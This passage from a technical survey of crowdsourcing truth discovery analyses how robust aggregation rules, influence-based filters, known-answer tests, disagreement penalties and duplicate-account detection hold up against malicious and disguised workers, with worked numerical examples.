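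## Aggregation rules designed to limit crafted answers

A requester who cannot hide the answers from an attacker can still change the rule that combines them. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate gross errors in data, offers rules whose output a small group cannot move very far. A common measure of this resistance is the breakdown point, the smallest share of answers an attacker must replace to move the output any distance they like. The mean of ten answers has a breakdown point of one in ten, because a single answer can be any number. The median has a breakdown point of five in ten. With four false answers, the two middle values still lie within the range of the six honest ones.

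### What a median limits

The breakdown point measures resistance to false answers of unlimited size. In the attack Fang and colleagues describe, malicious workers keep every false value within the range of the honest answers, and a median can then be no more accurate than a mean. The table assumes ten honest answers that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, plus equally weighted false answers.

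| False answers added | Average shift of the median, false values at or above the top honest answer | Average shift of the mean, false values equal to the top honest answer | Average shift of the mean, false values 1,000 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 91 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 167 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 231 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 286 |

The median does not depend on how far away a false answer is, but every answer added at the top moves the middle of the list up by half a place. The median does better relative to the mean when each item has more honest answers, because their range widens and false answers can shift the mean further. With 124 honest answers and 53 false ones, the median shifts by about 5.6 points and the mean by about 7.7.

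CRH with absolute distance already uses a weighted median, which breaks down when malicious workers hold half the weight on an item, even if they are fewer than half the workers. If each has *r* times an honest worker's weight, they need to make up only 1/(1 + *r*) of the workers, or a third when *r* = 2. Disguise lowers this breakdown point by raising malicious workers' weights. The median also does not exclude any workers, so a worker who lies on a few items and agrees with the others on the rest keeps a good record.

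Using the median to limit crafted answers makes estimates less precise when nobody attacks. In a large crowd of equally accurate workers with normally distributed errors, the median's variance is 57% higher than the mean's.

### The median of group averages

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Median-of-Weighted-Average (MWA), updates weights as CRH does but computes each consensus differently. It sorts the answers to an item by value, divides them into groups, takes the weighted average of each group, and uses the median of those averages as the consensus. It then updates the weights and repeats.

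Suppose ten honest workers with equal weights rate the anger in a headline, and the program uses five groups. In the second row, two malicious workers who both answer 60 replace the honest workers who answered 5 and 15.

| Case | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0, 5 | 10, 15 | 18, 22 | 25, 35 | 50, 60 | 20 |
| Two malicious | 0, 10 | 18, 22 | 25, 35 | 50, 60 | 60, 60 | 30 |

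Because the program sorts the answers first, the group averages are also in order, and their median is always the average of group 3. The rule is therefore a weighted average of the central answers. The attack raises the consensus by ten points, even though the consensus then comes entirely from two honest answers, 25 and 35. The plain mean also rises by ten points, from 24 to 34.

MWA does better in two other cases. If the malicious workers answer 2,000 instead of 60, the mean rises to 422, but MWA still gives 30. If they answer 60 but have earned twice the honest weight, the weighted mean rises to 38.3, but MWA again gives 30 because weights matter only within the middle group. MWA removes most of the extra influence that a good record gives a disguised worker, but it does the same to honest workers. If the worker who answered 22 in the first row had three times the weight of the one who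 answered 18, the consensus would move only from 20 to 21.

On Weather, with 30% malicious workers, MWA still left an average squared shift of 14.57, or about 3.8 degrees. This is probably because false readings change which honest readings fall in the middle. An average item has about 124 honest readings and 53 false ones, and if all the false ones are at the top, the middle fifth consists of honest readings from roughly the 58th to the 85th percentile. Fang and colleagues instead explain that a higher malicious share puts more malicious workers into each group. That would be true of random groups, but sorting sends extreme answers to the ends.

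With five equal groups, MWA is a weighted form of the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the answers at each end and averages the rest. *PoCQ* (2026), a paper on federated learning (many devices training one shared model), notes that a trimmed mean requires knowing the number of adversaries. Choosing the number of groups in MWA involves a similar assumption, although Fang and colleagues present the method as needing no knowledge of an attack. With five groups, false answers enter the middle group once they exceed 40% of the item's answers. With four, which the researchers used for Emotion, the consensus is the average of the two central groups, and false answers enter those groups once they exceed 25%.

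### Removing the most influential workers

Their second defence, Maximize Influence of Estimation (MIE), is meant to find and remove malicious workers. For each worker, it computes the consensus on every item with and without that worker, adds up the squared changes, and divides by the number of items the worker answered. It then removes the workers with the highest scores and runs CRH on the remaining workers' answers.

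MIE reduced the damage more than MWA did, but Fang and colleagues caution that the two are not directly comparable. MIE assumes the requester knows that an attack is under way, what the attacker wants and how many workers are malicious, but not which items they have targeted.

Finding the most influential group of workers is harder than finding the most influential individuals because there are far too many possible groups to test. Fang and colleagues avoid this by defining a group's influence as the sum of its members' individual influences. They prove that picking workers one at a time achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. But picking the highest scores always maximizes a plain sum, so the procedure just ranks workers by individual influence. The definition is the method's weak point, because removing several workers together can have a very different effect from the sum of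 their individual influences.

For example, ten workers answer one item, and their answers are weighted equally. Of the seven honest workers, five answer 50, one answers 0 and one answers 100. The three malicious workers answer 80. The mean is 59, and without the malicious workers it would be 50.

| Workers removed | New mean | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| The one who answered 0 | 65.6 | 43.0 |
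| The one who answered 100 | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| One malicious worker | 56.7 | 5.4 |
| One who answered 50 | 60.0 | 1.0 |
| The workers who answered 0 and 100, and one malicious worker | 58.6 | 0.2 |
| All three malicious workers | 50.0 | 81.0 |

A requester who knows that three workers are malicious would use MIE to remove the three with the highest individual scores, who are the two careless honest workers and one of the liars. Removing these three together changes almost nothing, even though their scores add up to 69. Removing the three liars would repair the result completely, but their scores add up to only 16. The liars mask one another because when the program removes one, the other two keep the mean where it was. Averaging over many items helps only if the malicious workers stand out on enough of them.

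The ranking can also penalize good workers. On an item with two answers that are 10 points apart, removing either worker moves the mean by 5 points. On an item with ten answers, removing a worker who is 10 points from the mean moves it by only 1.1. People who report from places that few others visit therefore look influential, even if they are the only ones there reporting the correct temperature.

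MIE also removes as many workers as the requester specifies, whether or not that many are malicious. If four malicious workers are added to the 38 honest ones on Emotion and the requester believes that a fifth of the crowd is malicious, MIE will remove eight workers, at least four of them honest. Four average honest workers supply more than a tenth of the honest ratings.

For multiple-choice answers with privacy noise, Zheng and colleagues search for the whole group of workers to remove instead of ranking individuals. Their program keeps 20 candidate groups, combines and alters them for up to 1,000 rounds, and retains those that best reduce the deviation caused by the attack. This can in principle find workers who mask one another, but the program still needs to be given the number of malicious workers. On the smile photographs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.9 with weak privacy protection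 (ε = 2.8) and 0.73 with strong protection (ε = 1). This is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious worker looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The method outperformed a version of MWA adapted to the same noise.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* describes a way to reduce suspected workers' influence on multiple-choice items without deleting their answers. The program runs EM on the suspects' answers alone to produce one label per item, then combines that label with the other workers' answers as if it came from a single extra worker. This limits a correctly identified group of liars to one vote per item, while honest workers wrongly flagged as suspects still contribute something.

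### A filter before CRH

MIE measures influence on a consensus that the malicious workers have already shifted. *Robust Truth Discovery Against Data Poisoning in Mobile Crowdsensing* (Huang, Pan and Gong) evaluates the workers before computing any consensus. It estimates each worker's bias (average error) and variance from the differences between pairs of workers, removes everyone whose bias² + variance exceeds a threshold *T*, and runs ordinary CRH on the rest.

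The variance estimate resembles the spectral start for Dawid-Skene. If two unbiased workers err independently, the average squared difference between their answers is the sum of their variances. Suppose this average is 5 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C. Then the variances must be 1 for A, 4 for B and 9 for C.

Collusion breaks the calculation. Suppose A is honest with a variance of 1, while B and C submit identical answers with a variance of 9. The average squared difference is then 10 between A and each colluder, and 0 between the colluders, so the solution assigns a variance of 10 to A and zero to B and C. The method can still work when there are few colluders and many honest workers, because the colluders' differences from everybody else outweigh their agreement with each other.

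Huang and colleagues' derivation leaves out a term for the difference between two workers' biases. A constant bias therefore also inflates the estimated variance, so the method scores biased workers more harshly than the formula suggests.

They tested the filter on temperatures for 30 US cities from 16 weather websites, which they treated as honest, plus up to four malicious sources. Unlike Fang and colleagues, they measured error against the true temperatures. With *T* = 5, the filtered results under attack were more accurate than those of plain CRH with no attackers, because the filter also removed some poor websites.

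The results depended heavily on the threshold. With 20% malicious sources, thresholds between 3 and 20 improved on plain CRH. A threshold of 50 removed no sources, and the lowest thresholds removed so many good websites that the result was worse than leaving the attackers in. Huang and colleagues could see which thresholds worked because they had the true temperatures, which a requester would not have.

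### Extra caution on contested items

Tahmasebian's methods, Edge-NN and Edge-PGM, start from the items instead of the workers. They look for yes/no items on which the leading answer has at most a set share of the votes, usually 55%. These leading answers are the easiest to overturn, so the methods try to strengthen them by filling in answers for workers who did not label those items.

It does this by matrix factorisation, which recommendation systems use to predict how a customer would rate a film. The program gives every worker and every item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a worker's list by an item's list reproduces the known answers. The same multiplication predicts the missing answers.

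Edge-NN then passes the completed data to the neural network LAA-S, but uses the output of Dawid-Skene as the starting belief about the labels, where LAA-S normally uses the majority vote. Edge-PGM instead runs GLAD with an initial difficulty of 10 for contested items and 1 for the others. In GLAD, a worker with ability 2 is right 88% of the time at difficulty 1 and 55% at difficulty 10, so answers on contested items at first give little evidence about the label or the workers.

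For the product pairs, Tahmasebian raised the limit to 65%. Each pair has three honest answers, so a pair that no malicious worker has answered is split either 3–0 or 2–1. Even a 2–1 split gives the leading answer 67%, just above the limit, so only pairs with additional answers can qualify. Because all the additional answers came from malicious workers, the limit selects only attacked pairs. This advantage would disappear on a platform where the number of honest answers varies.

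Filling in answers helped most when 20 to 30% of the workers were malicious. With few malicious workers, it lowered accuracy by adding errors to sound data. The best limit also depended on the share of malicious workers, which a requester does not know. Edge-NN did better than Edge-PGM when fewer than 20% of workers were malicious. It did worse above 20% because Edge-NN relies on Dawid-Skene, which failed completely beyond that point.

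### Reputation from earlier jobs

CRH weights workers only by their answers in the current job. *RDPP-TD* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines this weight with each worker's reputation from earlier rounds. In simulations of workers measuring weather and air quality, where 30% of the workers answered at random, this method and the plain median both had a third less error than CRH.

Reputation mattered more when malicious workers colluded and outnumbered honest ones. With 80% malicious workers, CRH, the mean and the median all failed, while the new method scored 0.820 on the researchers' measure of data quality. But those malicious workers had reputations of at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Wu and colleagues raised the limit to 0.5, the score fell to 0.413. With 40% malicious workers, the same change lowered it only from 0.976 to 0.913.

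Wu and colleagues also tested a version that excludes workers below a minimum reputation, and it kept the score above 0.9 even when 80% of workers were malicious. Both experiments assigned malicious workers low reputations and did not let them earn better ones by answering honestly for a while, as disguised workers would. *Truth Discovery Against Disguised Attack Mechanism in Crowdsourcing*, by Fang, Tang and colleagues (2024), addresses disguised workers by scoring every worker on questions with known answers.

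### Attackers who know the defence

The attacker could not respond to the defence in any of these tests. Fang and colleagues optimised their attack for plain CRH or GTM, and Huang and colleagues designed theirs for CRH without the filter. Tahmasebian used workers who lied on every item and an attack optimised against Dawid-Skene. Attacks built for Dawid-Skene also work on other methods, so her test was not easy, but the attacker did not account for the filled-in answers.

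These results could change considerably under an adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and redesigns the attack around it. An attacker who knew about MWA would have less reason to give up targets, because MWA gives little reward for a good record. MIE averages a worker's influence over all the items they answered. Malicious workers in the experiments answered only targets, but answering other items honestly would lower their scores.

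With a threshold of *T* = 5 and 30 cities, a source can have squared errors totalling 150 and still pass Huang and colleagues' filter, if the program estimates those errors correctly. The source can therefore be wrong by 12 degrees in one city if its readings are perfect everywhere else. The attack in their experiment instead pushed false values towards the edge of the honest range in all 30 cities, which makes a source easy to filter out.

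Zheng and colleagues study numeric answers with privacy noise and let the attacker adapt to the defense. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The requester commits to a test for malicious workers, and the attacker designs the most damaging answers that are likely to pass it. The program searches for the test under which this attacker does the least damage.

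The test measures whether a worker's answers look more like an attacker's or an honest worker's. For each answer, the program divides the answer's probability under a guess at the attacker's distribution by its probability for an honest worker with privacy noise, then takes the logarithm. It adds up each worker's logarithms over all items, rescales the totals so that the lowest in the crowd is 0 and the highest is 1, and deletes everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious workers but also removes more honest ones. Because somebody always scores 1, any threshold below 1 deletes at least one worker, even if the whole crowd is honest.

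On artificial data with strong privacy protection (ε = 0.1), the adaptive attack caused damage of 108.5 without a defence, measured as the squared change in the expected consensus. The defence reduced this by 54.2, or about half. The 2023 attack, which does not account for the defence, causes about the same damage when there is none, but the defence reduced its damage by 80.8. With the defence in place, an attacker who knew about it could therefore do roughly twice as much damage as one using the 2023 attack.

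The comparison with older defences is less clear. Zheng and colleagues report that on the artificial data, MWA reduced the damage by 26.3, Huang and colleagues' filter by 50.5, and the new defence by 181.9. The last figure cannot be for that dataset, where the total damage was only 108.5, and elsewhere the paper gives it for the Emotion dataset. If the other two figures are for the artificial data, the new defence reduced the damage there by 54.2, barely more than the filter's 50.5.

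The new test also depends on information that a requester may not have. It centres the distribution for honest workers on the consensus before the attack, but the requester receives honest and malicious answers together. In addition, the search for the best test finds only a local solution, so a different kind of attack might still evade the test.

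## Known-answer questions and filtering of individual workers

Known-answer questions are items whose correct answers the requester already has, mixed in with the rest. A false label that changes the consensus on an ordinary item improves the malicious worker's record, but a false label on a known-answer question always counts as a mistake.

### Anchoring Dawid-Skene

To use known answers in Dawid-Skene, the program fixes ω, the probability that an item's true answer is "yes", at 1 for items known to be "yes" and at 0 for items known to be "no". The E-step does not update these values. The M-step is unchanged, so each known item counts in full towards the workers' error rates.

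A known answer breaks the label-swap symmetry. In the earlier example with four workers, the answers fitted equally well whether A, B and C were honest or D was. If the requester knows that item 1 is "yes", as A, B and C said, then with the error rates from the first round, the answers to item 1 are 24 times as likely if A, B and C are honest as if D is. If the known answer is "no", they are 24 times as likely if D is honest, even though D is outnumbered three to one.

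Known answers change which solution fits best, but EM can still stop at the wrong one. In the earlier case, each item had 20 answers, eight of them from workers who always lie, and one reweighting made every item wrong. If 10% of each worker's items have known answers, the first M-step estimates an accuracy of 56% for honest workers and 53% for liars, and the next consensus is right on 93% of the other items. If only 5% have known answers, the liars' estimated accuracy is still slightly higher, and the consensus is right on 27%. If nine of the 20 answers came from liars, about a third of the items would need known answers before honest workers had the higher estimate.

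The program needs far fewer known-answer questions if it takes its initial error rates from those questions alone. Ten per worker are enough to separate liars who get all of them wrong from honest workers who get about eight right. EM then begins near the correct solution.

Disguised workers are harder to correct for. Suppose a malicious worker answers 100 items, ten of them with known answers, and lies on 15% of both kinds. If every lie on an ordinary item changes the consensus, the anchored fit counts those lies as correct and estimates the worker's accuracy at 98.5%. Scoring the worker on known answers alone gives about 85%, which is correct, and cuts the log-odds weight from 4.18 to 1.73. But an honest worker who is right 80% of the time has a weight of only 1.39, so even with a perfect measurement of average accuracy, the malicious worker has more influence than the honest one on the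 items that matter to the attacker.

### How many known answers an honest crowd needs

*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, compares the same two uses of known answers for numeric items. The two-stage method scores workers on known answers only, and the joint method fits the known and ordinary items together. In the simplest model, each worker's error is a constant bias plus random noise of variance σ². Without known answers, the biases cannot be determined from the data, as with the liar who added ten to every value.

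If each worker answers *k* known items and each ordinary item gets *r* answers, the two-stage method has an expected squared error of

(σ²/*r*)(1 + 1/*k*)

More known items make the second factor smaller, but they use up answers that would have raised *r*. For a worker who gives ℓ answers, the best *k* is close to √ℓ. With 100 answers, the exact optimum is nine, and using either one or 50 known items would raise the error by about two thirds. The joint method needs fewer known items, roughly ℓ/√*n* when there are *n* ordinary items and *n* workers. This is about three when ℓ is 100 and *n* is 1,000.

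These results assume honest workers. Liu and colleagues warn that the joint method may perform poorly when its model is wrong, as it is for a worker who lies only on selected items. Three known answers may be plenty for correcting a worker whose answers are consistently too high, but they are very few for catching one who usually tells the truth.

### The arithmetic of detection

A worker who lies on 15% of items and answers the rest correctly has a 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, chance of answering ten random known-answer questions without a mistake. The chance falls to 4% for 20 questions and 0.03% for 50. If honest workers never made mistakes, a requester could catch nearly all such liars with 50 questions. Catching 95% of workers who lie on a share p of items would take about 3/p questions, or about 300 if they lie on only 1%.

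An honest worker who is right 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of a perfect score on ten questions, so a requester who requires one will reject more honest workers than malicious ones. Lowering the pass mark to eight does not help, because 82% of the malicious workers pass and only 68% of the honest ones do. In Chen and colleagues' ten-question test, SubPac's workers also scored about as well on average as honest workers.

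The malicious worker in this calculation knows every right answer. A more realistic one judges items as well as honest workers do but reports the opposite of that judgment 15% of the time. The table shows how many known-answer questions the requester would need to catch 95% of such workers while rejecting 5% of honest ones. It assumes that honest workers are all equally accurate and that the requester knows their accuracy.

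| Honest workers right on test items | Malicious workers right | Questions needed per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 84% | about 40 |
| 90% | 78% | about 100 |
| 80% | 71% | about 250 |
| 65% | 60.5% | about 1,250 |

Real crowds are harder to sort because honest workers differ in accuracy. An honest worker who gets 71% right has the same expected score as the malicious worker in the third row, so no number of random questions will separate the two.

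### Which items to use as tests

Easy questions may fail to catch disguised workers, who rarely lie on easy items. These questions do well in the table because honest workers rarely get them wrong. Suppose half the items are clear and half are contested, and a malicious worker lies on 30% of the contested items and never on the clear ones. Easy questions will then never expose the lies. If honest workers are right on 65% of contested items, the malicious worker is right on 56%, and telling them apart takes about 320 questions.

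The most useful test items are therefore those that honest workers usually label correctly but an attacker would want to mislabel. For example, a requester who suspects an attack on one company's products could test workers on clear cases involving that company. The requester must guess the attacker's aim, and the test gives no protection if the guess is wrong.

The questions also have to cover every label. Ipeirotis (2011) gives the example of a worker who rated nearly every website G, and so was right on 99.9% of the G sites and 0.8% of the X sites. This worker would score 85% on a test in which 85% of the sites are G, but 50% on a test with equal numbers of G and X sites.

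### Cost and renewal

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, note that getting enough correct answers to the test questions can be difficult and expensive. Workers must also be paid for the time they spend on the test. Giving 50 questions to each of the 176 workers on the product data would take 8,800 answers, enough to give each of the 8,315 pairs a fourth answer. With 250 questions each, the test would take 44,000 answers, compared with 24,945 in the whole dataset.

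Reusing questions saves expert time but weakens the test, because workers can learn to recognise reused test items, as Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. Shuffling the questions or generating them by program does not fully prevent this. A requester can retire each question after a fixed number of uses, but experts must then answer more questions. If every question on the product data were used for only 20 workers, the 50-question test would need 440 questions with expert answers.

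The requester can also choose the test items after collecting the answers, by drawing a random sample of ordinary items and having an expert label them. Workers cannot recognise these questions in advance, and they don't have to answer any extra ones. This works best when each item has many answers. Checking 200 of the 1,000 tweets would test the average worker on 47 answers. Checking 200 product pairs would test the average worker on only three or four, and the expert would have to label more than a third of the dataset to reach 50 answers per worker on average. Because the malicious answers have already been collected, the requester has to recompute the consensus without the workers who failed.

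### Penalties for disagreement

Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman's own method, first proposed in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), needs no known answers. It applies to yes/no items and ignores those on which all workers agree. For each other item, it assigns a total penalty of 1 to the workers who said "yes" and a total penalty of 1 to those who said "no". The requester removes the workers with the highest penalties and runs Dawid-Skene or another method on the remaining answers.

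The soft version divides each penalty equally among the workers who gave the same answer. If four workers say "yes" and one says "no", each "yes" worker gets a penalty of 0.25 and the "no" worker gets a penalty of 1. A worker's score is their average penalty over the disputed items they answered. In the four-worker example, A, B and C each score 0.37 and D scores 0.9.

The hard version gives each whole penalty to one worker on that side and adds up each worker's penalties instead of averaging them. It spreads the penalties as evenly as possible by minimising the sum of *d*(*d* + 1)/2 over all workers, where *d* is the number of penalties a worker receives. D was alone on four items, so D must take all four of those penalties. The other six can be split evenly, with two each for A, B and C.

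The difference between the soft and hard penalties matters when malicious workers outnumber honest ones on individual items. Suppose 100 honest workers, who are always right, together supply five answers to each of 300 items, and ten malicious workers answer all 300 wrongly. The soft penalty is 1/5 for every honest worker and 1/10 for every malicious one, so the filter would remove honest workers. Under the hard version, each group receives 300 penalties in total, which comes to 30 per malicious worker and three per honest worker.

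### What the proofs cover

For the soft penalty, Jagabathula and colleagues proved that if nobody is malicious and average accuracy exceeds one half, more accurate workers have lower expected penalties. If malicious workers answer "yes" to everything, honest workers have lower expected penalties than malicious workers only if the honest share multiplied by honest accuracy exceeds one half, which is also the tipping point for majority voting. A second condition becomes stricter as the share of true "yes" items grows, because always answering "yes" is then right more often. When both conditions hold, the number of answers needed per worker grows only with the logarithm of the number of workers. The filter still removes some honest workers with low accuracy.

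The hard penalty guarantees a limit on how many items malicious workers can make wrong, even if they collude, see every honest answer and answer as they like. The guarantee applies to a rule that compares the two workers charged for each item and chooses the answer of the one with fewer penalties. In the example with 300 items, ten malicious workers can cause at most 60 errors under this rule. Majority voting, and EM started from it, get all 300 items wrong when those ten workers always lie.

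A method that judges workers only by their answers cannot eliminate the damage that malicious workers do. A malicious worker can give the opposite answer to an honest worker on every item, and no one can tell from the answers which of the two is lying. A larger group of malicious workers can do the same to an equally large group of honest ones.

The guaranteed limit on damage grows with the share of honest workers who make mistakes. If all of them make mistakes, the limit no longer rules out an attack that changes every item. The guarantee would therefore offer no practical protection on the smile photographs, where the average worker was right 65% of the time.

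### Results with and without planted attackers

The 2017 paper tested the filter on five real datasets without adding any attackers. With the hard penalty, removing up to ten workers raised the average accuracy of majority voting from 78.8% to 81.7% and of EM from 79.1% to 81.8%. Most of EM's gain came from one dataset of judgments about whether documents were relevant to a topic, where accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.2%. EM's average gain on the other four datasets was 0.6 percentage points.

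These figures are optimistic, because Jagabathula and colleagues report the best result from removing one to ten workers, and a requester without the true labels would not know how many to remove. Across all the cases they tried, the hard-penalty filter matched or improved the original accuracy 70% of the time and lowered it the other 30%. Many of the removed workers had given almost every item the same label or had answered without regard to the truth.

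In 2014 Jagabathula and colleagues simulated a crowd of 100 workers, about 30 of them malicious, and removed the 15 workers with the highest penalties. When the attackers always lied, 92.5% of the removed workers were malicious if the attackers had answered few items, and 59.4% if they had answered many. In the second case, filtering still reduced majority voting's errors by 15.6%, but it increased EM's errors by 49.4% because EM could no longer reverse the deleted answers.

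### Do disguised workers escape the penalties?

Miao and colleagues argue that these filters classify workers who agree with the majority as normal, and so "will fail to detect" malicious workers who agree with it on some items. They did not test either filter against their attack.

A calculation supports them on the soft penalty. Jagabathula and colleagues derive the expected penalty for a right and a wrong answer when each item has *r* answers and the crowd's accuracy is μ:

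right: (1 − (1 − μ)^*r*) / (*r*μ)

wrong: (1 − μ^*r*) / (*r*(1 − μ))

Workers who give the same answer to an item split a penalty of 1 equally. With eight answers per item and 80% accuracy, the average penalty is 0.16 for a correct answer and 0.52 for a wrong one. An honest worker who is wrong on 20% of items therefore averages 0.23, while a malicious worker who lies on a random 15% and answers the rest correctly averages 0.21. If the malicious worker lies only on items where the other seven workers split four to three in favor of the correct answer, the penalty for each lie is only 0.25, because three honest workers share it, and the average drops to about 0.17. A filter that removes the workers with the highest average penalties would remove honest workers first.

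The hard penalty would probably not separate the honest worker from the malicious one either if everyone answers the same number of items. The program must penalize a particular worker only when nobody else gave the same answer. Per 100 items, this happens about four times to the honest worker and three times to the malicious one. The average worker receives about 21 penalties, so the program can easily even out the totals. A malicious account that lies on far more items than honest workers answer could still stand out, as in the example with 300 items.

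The limit on total damage holds whether or not the filter identifies anyone, so Miao and colleagues' reply does not affect it. However, the limit is weak on the smile data, where their attack did best.

Known-answer tests and penalties both score one account at a time. If five accounts follow the same strategy and each answers 50 known-answer questions, together they provide 250 answers about that strategy, as many as the third row of the detection table requires. To combine those answers, the requester first has to find out which accounts belong together.

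## Coordinated accounts and workers who share the same errors

Dawid-Skene counts every answer as separate evidence because it assumes that workers err independently. A "yes" from a worker who is right 80% of the time adds 1.39 to an item's log-odds. If that worker runs five accounts and enters the same answer in each, the five answers add 6.93. Starting from even odds, the posterior for "yes" rises to 0.999 instead of 0.8, although the requester has only one person's judgment.

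### Three accounts against four workers

Suppose three duplicate accounts say "no" on an item and four independent honest workers say "yes". In the one-coin version of Dawid-Skene, the duplicates win if three times the weight of each duplicate exceeds four times the weight of each honest worker. The table shows how high the duplicates' estimated accuracy must be for this to happen.

| Estimated accuracy of each honest worker | Estimated accuracy each duplicate must exceed |
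|---|---|
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% |

The duplicates can reach these figures even if they are no more accurate than the honest workers. Suppose all seven accounts answer every yes/no item in a job, and each worker, including the person behind the duplicates, is right 80% of the time. In the first majority vote, the duplicates are outvoted only when all four honest workers disagree with them, which happens on 8% of items. The duplicates agree with the consensus on the other 92%, while each honest worker agrees with it on 76% of items. These agreement rates give the duplicates a combined weight of 7.2 and the honest workers 4.7, so the next consensus matches the duplicates' answer on every item.

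That consensus is right on 80% of items, no better than one person working alone. A majority vote of the seven accounts would have been right on 88%, and a majority vote of the five people on 94%. If the person behind the duplicates is an attacker, they can lie on a few chosen items, and each lie will become the consensus.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Frequent agreement is weak evidence of coordination, because good workers agree whenever they are both right. Two honest workers who are each right 97% of the time agree on at least 94% of items.

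Matching mistakes are stronger evidence of duplicate accounts than agreement in general. If there are five labels and errors are spread evenly, two independent workers who both get an item wrong pick the same wrong label 25% of the time, while duplicates always do. If two independent workers both get ten items wrong, the chance that they pick the same wrong label on all ten is about one in a million. But the requester has to know which answers are mistakes, and if the duplicates control the consensus, the honest answers will be marked wrong. On yes/no items, two wrong answers always match, so the only clue is how often two workers are wrong on the same items.

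Checking every pair also produces false alarms. Sixty honest workers form 1,770 pairs. If each worker is right on 80% of yes/no items and both workers in each pair label the same 200 items, a pair agrees on 68% of them on average. By chance, about 70 of the pairs will agree on 74% or more. Two accounts that coordinate their lies on 5% of items, and otherwise err independently at the same rate as honest workers, will agree on only about 70%. A requester who investigated the most similar pairs would probably find honest workers first.

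### Grouping accounts before testing them

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, sort accounts into groups and then test each group with known-answer questions. For each pair of accounts, their program takes the items that both answered and subtracts the share on which they disagree from the share on which they agree. It multiplies the result by a factor that depends on the number *n* of common items:

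2/(1 + θ^−*n*) − 1

With θ = 1.3, the factor is 0.13 for one common item, 0.37 for three and 0.86 for ten, so a single matching answer barely links two accounts. The program repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until the similarity between the remaining groups falls below a threshold. The threshold is the expected similarity between a duplicate and an honest worker, plus a small margin.

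The worked example has two honest workers, three duplicates and eight items. One honest worker gave six correct answers but matched the majority on only two of them, while one duplicate matched the majority on all six of its answers, most of which were wrong. The program separates the duplicates from the honest workers, and two questions with known answers are then enough to identify the honest group.

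Testing accounts as a group pools their answers to the known-answer questions, but this helps only if the accounts answer different questions. Five accounts that give identical answers to the same 50 questions provide no more evidence than one account.

An honest worker with only one or two answers may be grouped with the duplicates because they share no items with other honest workers. Yuan and colleagues wait to classify such workers until they have given more answers, which avoids some false alarms but lets new accounts take part in the meantime.

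The threshold is the weak point because it is set on the assumption that duplicates are right only as often as random guessers, and disguised accounts are right far more often. With yes/no questions, an account that is right 85% of the time and an honest worker who is right 80% of the time agree on 71% of items, while two such honest workers agree on only 68%. The program would first join the disguised duplicates to one another and then merge them into the honest crowd. Yuan and colleagues place strategic attacks outside their scope and suggest catching them with other information, such as user profiles.

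Wang, Wang and Miao (2020) combine truth discovery with adaptive testing, which gives suspected groups questions whose answers are already known. If 20 of 200 accounts look coordinated, giving 50 questions to each of those 20 takes 1,000 answers instead of the 10,000 needed to test everyone, but this works only if the coordinated accounts are among those tested.

### The pattern in pairwise agreement

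The arithmetic behind the spectral start for Dawid-Skene can also reveal workers who are not independent. For example, four workers label yes/no items, and A is right 90% of the time, B 80%, and C and D 70% each. If their errors are independent, doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of the two workers' factors, which are 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 each for C and D.

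There are three ways to split the four workers into two pairs, and each split gives a product of the two pairs' results. If all four workers err independently, this product is always 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.077. If C and D are duplicates, they agree on every item, so the result for their pair is 1 instead of 0.16. The product is then 0.48 for the split that pairs C with D, and still 0.077 for the other two. The requester can detect this difference without knowing any correct answers.

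*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* extends this idea to full confusion matrices. It arranges the agreement rates in a table with a row and a column for each worker. If there are *K* labels and workers err independently, the table has rank at most *K*², ignoring the diagonal, so every column is a weighted sum of the same *K*² or fewer basic columns. If malicious workers cannot see honest workers' answers, their agreement rates with honest workers still fit this pattern, but their agreement rates with one another may not.

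The program first separates the table into a low-rank part and a sparse remainder, which contains isolated oddities. It then tries to build each worker's column from a few other workers' columns, and uses the results to divide the workers into two groups. To decide which group is honest, the requester must either assume that most workers are honest or know one trustworthy worker.

The main simulation had 60 workers and 5,000 items with three possible labels, and each worker labeled about a fifth of the items. The malicious workers all gave the same wrong label on half the items and the correct label on the rest. As the share of malicious workers grew, the accuracy of Dawid-Skene quickly fell to about 50%, as would be expected if it got nearly every attacked item wrong. The new method identified almost all the malicious workers and stayed accurate.

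In a harder test, the malicious workers made independent mistakes on the items they were not attacking, as honest workers do. When they made up 30% of the crowd and attacked only a small share of the items, the program put all the workers in one group and detected none of the malicious ones. It also misclassified workers when about 20% of the crowd was malicious and attacked half the items, though the consensus labels remained accurate. On some of the six real datasets, accuracy dipped when 10% of the workers were malicious, possibly because the clustering step works poorly with groups of very unequal size.

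The method also requires more than *K*² honest workers (more than 25 for five labels) and enough shared items to measure each pair's agreement. In the simulation, an average pair shared about 200 items. In the dataset of web search results, with 2,665 items and 88 answers per worker, an average pair would share only about three if assignment were random. The malicious workers added to that dataset answered about 30% of the items and lied on at least half of those, so they were much easier to find than a disguised worker with an ordinary workload.

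### When workers use the same model

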